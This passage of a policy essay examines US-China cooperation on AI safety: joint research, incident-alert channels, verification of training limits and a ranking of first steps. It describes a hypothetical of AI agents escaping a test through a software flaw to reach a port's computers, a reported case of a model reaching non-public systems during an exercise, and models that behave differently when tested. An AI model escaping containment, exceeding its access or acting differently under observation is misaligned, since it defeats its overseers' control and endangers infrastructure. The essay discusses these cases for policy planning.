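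Li argues that these contacts survived because private foundations pay for most of them, so governments cannot end them by withdrawing support. That independence also limits their influence. Li writes that the dialogues have authority because their participants advise governments, but he also complains that their work rarely reaches American policymakers. The complaint seems more accurate, since no American or Chinese law enforces the red lines. Agreeing on research topics is also much easier than doing the research together.

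### How much safety research was lost

Joint American and Chinese papers on AI safety have held up better than one might expect. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as American safety researchers' most frequent foreign partner and remained so through the China Initiative. Most American safety papers had no foreign co-author, however, and the paper's reliable data end in 2022.

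The field was also small. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 safety-related articles between 2018 and 2023, or 2% of AI research, using a very broad definition of safety. About 30% had American authors. ETO doesn't say how many also had Chinese authors, but *Whose fairness?* (2026) found that in the neighbouring field of AI bias, 13 of 389 papers with American authors did. If the proportion was the same in safety, there were about 450 joint safety papers in those six years. Even if tension prevented as many joint papers as were published, the loss was about 1% of the field's output. The real proportion could easily be two or three times as high, but the loss would still be small compared with what American and Chinese researchers published separately.

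A count of papers may understate the loss from reduced collaboration. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* found that joint AI papers have more influence than others, although this may be because the best scientists are more likely to find foreign partners. Each year of reduced collaboration is also a greater loss now than it would have been in 2018, because China has more to contribute. ETO's *AI safety* counts 588 safety articles from Tsinghua between 2019 and 2024, more than from MIT or Stanford.

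The larger loss is probably of people with ties to both countries. A Chinese student who did not go to an American university in 2019 might otherwise be working on safety at an American laboratory now, with friends at Chinese ones. Nobody has counted such students, and nobody can count the safety findings that companies keep to themselves, such as how a model behaved in a dangerous test. Those findings might be the most useful thing for the two countries to share, but there was little sharing to lose because companies also keep them from domestic competitors.

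## What the two countries could do together without giving away an advantage

A company that tells a rival how its model behaved in a dangerous test might help the rival avoid an accident, but it might also show the rival how to get more out of its own models. In their 2025 paper on cooperation between geopolitical rivals, Bucknall and colleagues try to separate joint safety work that carries little risk of this kind from work that carries more. They describe four risks:

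- The work could make AI in general more capable. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, is a safety technique that also improves the model's performance.
- It could help the rival more than the country that is ahead.
- It could expose secrets about something other than AI. A joint study of AI attacks on power grids might require each country to describe the weak points of its own grid.
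- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both countries use.

### Which joint work is safest

Bucknall and colleagues consider research on verification one of the two safer areas. An inspector usually confirms something the other side has already declared, such as how much compute a company used, so learns little new. They compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, whose members could fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. But an inspector in a data centre might see how its owner guards it, and a country that helped design a checking tool could build in a flaw that let it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people who find flaws in them.

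The other safer area is protocols, meaning written definitions and procedures, such as what counts as an AI incident or how a company should protect its model's parameters. Protocols mostly record what both countries already know. The main danger is political, because governments and companies often try to write standards that favour themselves.

Shared infrastructure is riskier, because a computing cluster that both countries used for safety experiments could also train a dangerous model. Sharing software for running tests exposes little, and Britain has already published its own.

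Evaluations, or tests of what a model can do, carry different risks. Testers have to get the best possible performance out of a model to find out how dangerous it is, and their methods may also improve it in ordinary use. Researchers found, for instance, that telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction in. A test of a dangerous skill also lets anyone who wants that skill measure their progress.

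Bucknall and colleagues do not tell governments to avoid the two riskier areas, and they did not compare the benefits of the four areas. The Carnegie Endowment would start with one of the riskier ones, tests for extreme dangers. It notes that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests, with results that Jack Clark of Anthropic called similar to his company's. If both countries already have similar tests, they give away less by comparing them.

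Some questions about testing are also less sensitive than others. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie, quoted in the state newspaper China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), suggests discussing how to test models that behave differently when they notice they are being tested, and how to build test environments that can contain them. Experts could discuss both without mentioning viruses or cyberattacks.

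CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* proposes that each country test any AI it uses in nuclear, military or crisis decisions before deploying it, without sharing parameters, code or classified data. This would expose almost nothing, but neither country would know whether the other had run the tests.

### An alert about an escaped AI system

Suppose an American company's AI agents escape from a test one Friday night. They spread through a flaw in widely used server software and reach the computers that run a Chinese port.

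The two governments have published almost nothing about how the channel they agreed in September would handle this. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) has one sentence on the channel. The most detailed public design is Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, written for the think tank IAPS after the May summit. They propose a voluntary channel, run by civilian agencies, that carries only technical facts.

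Neither government has published a threshold for what would trigger an alert. Elmgren and Koh define an incident as an event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. The port example would qualify if the cranes were at risk, but a real case from June 2026 probably would not. EconoTimes reports that an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise, and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patients' records. Another government might still badly want to know that AI agents had begun to get out of their test environments. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, use a different criterion, describing the proposed alerts as covering incidents that threaten national security.

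The US government would also have to learn of an incident in time to warn China. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, points out that governments know about their own nuclear weapons, while private companies have the information about AI incidents. Some of this year's hacking incidents became known only because companies reported themselves. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the European Union had made such reports compulsory by July 2025. California has since required them from large developers, but it allows 15 days for most incidents and 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger. Without a faster federal rule, the US government could promise to warn China promptly and still hear about the escape from China first.

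Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department send the alert with technical help from CAISI, and that China's foreign ministry receive it together with the Cyberspace Administration. A call on the existing line between the two defence ministries needs 48 hours' notice. Chinese officials did not answer the presidential line, which the two countries announced in 1998, after American bombs hit their embassy in Belgrade in 1999 or after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001. By contrast, Washington and Moscow used their hotline dozens of times, according to War on the Rocks. Elmgren and Koh want officials to use the AI channel routinely, so that it still works when relations are bad. The governments have not said who will staff it.

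To protect the port, Chinese engineers would need to know when the agents escaped, which kinds of computer they attack, how to recognise their traffic, and whether the company can stop them. They would not need the model's parameters, its training methods or the code it used to break in. The two governments have not published a standard form for sending this information. Al-Sayed thinks that drawing one up would make them settle practical questions in advance. Her model is the 1987 US-Soviet agreement that set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, because those centres exchange short messages in a fixed format at any hour.

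The flaw in the server software is the most valuable secret in the message. If the Americans name it, Chinese state hackers could use it against any company that hasn't yet fixed it, but withholding it would leave the port exposed. The Americans could instead send instructions for recognising and blocking the agents, and name the flaw once a fix exists. A skilled hacker might still work out the flaw from those instructions, but the advantage would last only until most organisations had installed the fix. China would also learn that an American model can break into such software and that its developer failed to contain it, but this would probably become public anyway.

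**How they would handle a false alarm.** If the company discovers on Saturday that an ordinary criminal caused the damage, the State Department should withdraw the alert through the same channel and explain why. It should also say how sure it is when it first sends the alert, because even a doubtful alert can be useful. Precautions at the port that cost $1 million and would prevent $50 million of damage are worth taking if the alert has more than a 2% chance of being right. But people would learn to ignore the channel after too many false alarms, and they would be reluctant to use it if they were punished for honest mistakes.

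China could make a more dangerous mistake if it noticed the intrusion first and took it for an American attack. Al-Sayed warns that escaped agents could reach systems connected to nuclear command. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review suggests that the United States might answer some non-nuclear attacks with nuclear weapons, so American officials could make an equally dangerous mistake if they took escaped Chinese agents for a Chinese attack.

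A quick alert would help prevent this, but a government could also attack on purpose and call it an accident. The receiver should therefore act on the technical facts without having to accept the explanation. Elmgren and Koh would keep blame out of the channel. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends a joint review afterwards, which could compare the sender's explanation with the records. Neither government has published any rules for correcting or reviewing an alert.

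### What the nuclear rivals measured together

An alert requires little of either government, but a limit on AI training is of little use unless each can check that the other is complying. The United States and the Soviet Union had this problem after they signed a treaty in 1974 limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. American officials said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit, and the two governments disagreed about how to measure the size of an explosion. The US Senate had still not approved the treaty in the late 1980s.

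In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union tried out their methods for measuring nuclear tests on real explosions. Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada in August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan in September. The Americans favoured a cable buried near the bomb, which the shock wave crushed at a rate that showed how big the explosion was. Soviet officials preferred to measure tremors from a distance. In 1990 the two governments signed new rules that allowed both methods, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty took effect that December.

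The Americans opened a secret site to show that their cable was practical and would not reveal a weapon's design, and the Soviets opened one to show that measuring tremors was enough. They shared access, instruments and measurements, but no bomb designs.

Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping to advance arms control. But relations had already improved under Mikhail Gorbachev, and the two countries had signed a treaty on medium-range missiles the year before, so the experiment was probably as much a result of trust as a cause of it.

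China and the United States could try something similar with AI. Each would run a harmless training job on a few hundred chips, using public data and an old design, while the other tried to estimate how much compute it used. Neither would reveal its best methods. The comparison with nuclear tests is limited because compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, whereas the size of an explosion reveals a lot about a bomb. Developers also get more out of the same amount of compute every year.

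### Checking a limit on training

The draft treaty from MIRI shows what inspectors would have to find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those above 10²². They estimate that training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored building.

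The time a hidden cluster needs to reach the ban is:

time = 10²⁴ / (number of chips × calculations per second per chip × share of top speed achieved)

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations per second, and it is reasonable to assume that it runs at 40% of that speed during training. Sixteen H100s would then need about five years for a training run of 10²⁴ calculations, and a thousand would need about a month. If the 100,000 chips that may have been smuggled into China through Malaysia were as fast and sat in one secret cluster, they could in principle finish the run in seven hours. Inspectors could therefore tolerate losing track of a few dozen chips, but not thousands.

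| Method | State in 2026 | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Feasible for new chips, harder for those already sold | Smuggled chips, and what any chip is doing |
| Data-centre inspection | Usable now, but needs many inspectors | Undeclared sites, and changes between visits |
| Power use | Usable for very large sites | Small sites, and what the computers are doing |
| Records kept by chips | Mostly research | Older chips, and chips someone has tampered with |
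| Network and software records | Mostly research | Work at unmonitored sites |

Counting chips is easiest when they are made, because a few companies make nearly all the advanced ones. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests ways to check on them later, such as inspecting data centres by video or asking a buyer at short notice to return randomly chosen chips. If a buyer has secretly passed on 10% of its chips and officials ask for 20 at random, there is an 88% chance that at least one will be missing. This works only for chips officials know about, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) leaves open whether someone could use ordinary gaming chips, which are much harder to track, to break an agreement.

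*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that governments could start inspecting data centres now. It cites research showing that the strictest form of inspection, which adds chip tests and constant monitoring for deliberate deception, is not yet feasible. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuing physical access at first. They acknowledge that this could leak sensitive information, and an American company would be unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors into its data centres.

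Power use is easier to observe from outside. A thousand H100s with their cooling draw perhaps 1.5 megawatts, as many factories do, while 100,000 draw about as much as a small city. Grid records and satellite images could therefore reveal a huge secret cluster but would probably miss a small one. They also can't show whether a known data centre is training a new model or serving customers. Sensors inside the building might help, but the owner would have to agree to them.

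Chips could keep a record of their own work, but both governments would have to trust them. China has reason to be wary of American chips, and its internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in a chip made for the Chinese market. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes avoiding this problem by recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. Inspectors could use that record as evidence of what the computers had done. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes combining this kind of recording with whistleblower programmes and with re-running part of the work to see whether the results match.

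Software records could also help enforce limits on research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that automated tools review code and training data without showing them to the other country. According to the paper, governments would probably know about most large clusters, but cheaters might run small secret ones.

That gap matters because one method may not catch what another misses. If three independent methods each had a 50% chance of finding a hidden cluster, all three would miss it only one time in eight. But a small building full of smuggled chips could escape the chip count, the inspectors and the power check for much the same reasons. An informant might be the best way to find it.

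Inspectors could also check which models a company runs in its own data centres, but governments would have to check open-weight models before release.

### Would either government keep its word?

The fear that China would use talks to buy time is a good objection to pausing American development while the talks go on. This fear matters much less for talks on alerts, definitions and measurement trials, because the United States would not have to slow down or sell any chips during them. China might still demand something in return for taking part, as Elmgren and Koh say it has done before. They think this is less likely if both governments are about equally worried.

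Talks can also go on without producing anything useful. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the 2024 meeting in Geneva a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. At the Brookings event covered by China Daily, James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control is the wrong framework for now because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations. He would discuss standards and guidelines instead. A good test of the talks would be whether the two countries set a date for a first joint drill of the incident channel.

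China might not comply. Godek and Elmgren are encouraged by the two militaries' regular talks on safety at sea, but China cancelled those in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. Beijing might also hide an incident, as Chinese officials hid the spread of SARS in early 2003. That would do the United States little harm if it kept up its own monitoring and did not treat a lack of reports as a sign of safety. Breaking a limit on training would be much more serious, and current detection methods could miss a computing cluster large enough to do it.

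The United States might not comply either. It left the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, accusing Russia of violating it, and an American president could drop an informal channel much more easily than a treaty. American companies might also keep an incident quiet to protect their reputations or share prices. China already requires companies to report incidents, so its government may learn of them sooner than the American government does, but China may not tell the United States about them.

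### What to try first

This ranking is a judgment about which projects are worth their risks at the end of 2026.

| Rank | Joint work | Benefit | Exposure | Dependence on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Incident alerts, with regular drills | High in an emergency | Low, apart from unfixed flaws | Low |
| 2 | Shared definitions and reporting forms | Small alone, but alerts need them | Very low | Very low |
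| 3 | Trials of verification methods | Large if they lead to an agreement | Low with harmless training jobs | Low |
| 4 | Ways to test for loss of control | Moderate to high | Moderate | Moderate |
| 5 | Joint tests of cyber and biological skills | High | High | High |
| 6 | Checked limits on training | Potentially the highest | High | High with current methods |
| 7 | A shared computing cluster | Moderate | High | High |

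Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests an even smaller start, which he calls "selective sharing". Officials would discuss incidents that are already public before negotiating what each side must disclose. They could begin with the Australian case and ask whether it should have triggered an alert. That would expose almost nothing and soon show whether the two governments agree on what counts as a serious incident.

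Limits on training rank low mainly because nobody can yet check them well enough. Someone who expects AI to escape human control within two years might still put them first and accept the risk of being cheated. That person would also have the most reason to want the verification trials to start now, since the Soviet and American governments took two years to turn their experiment into rules both accepted.
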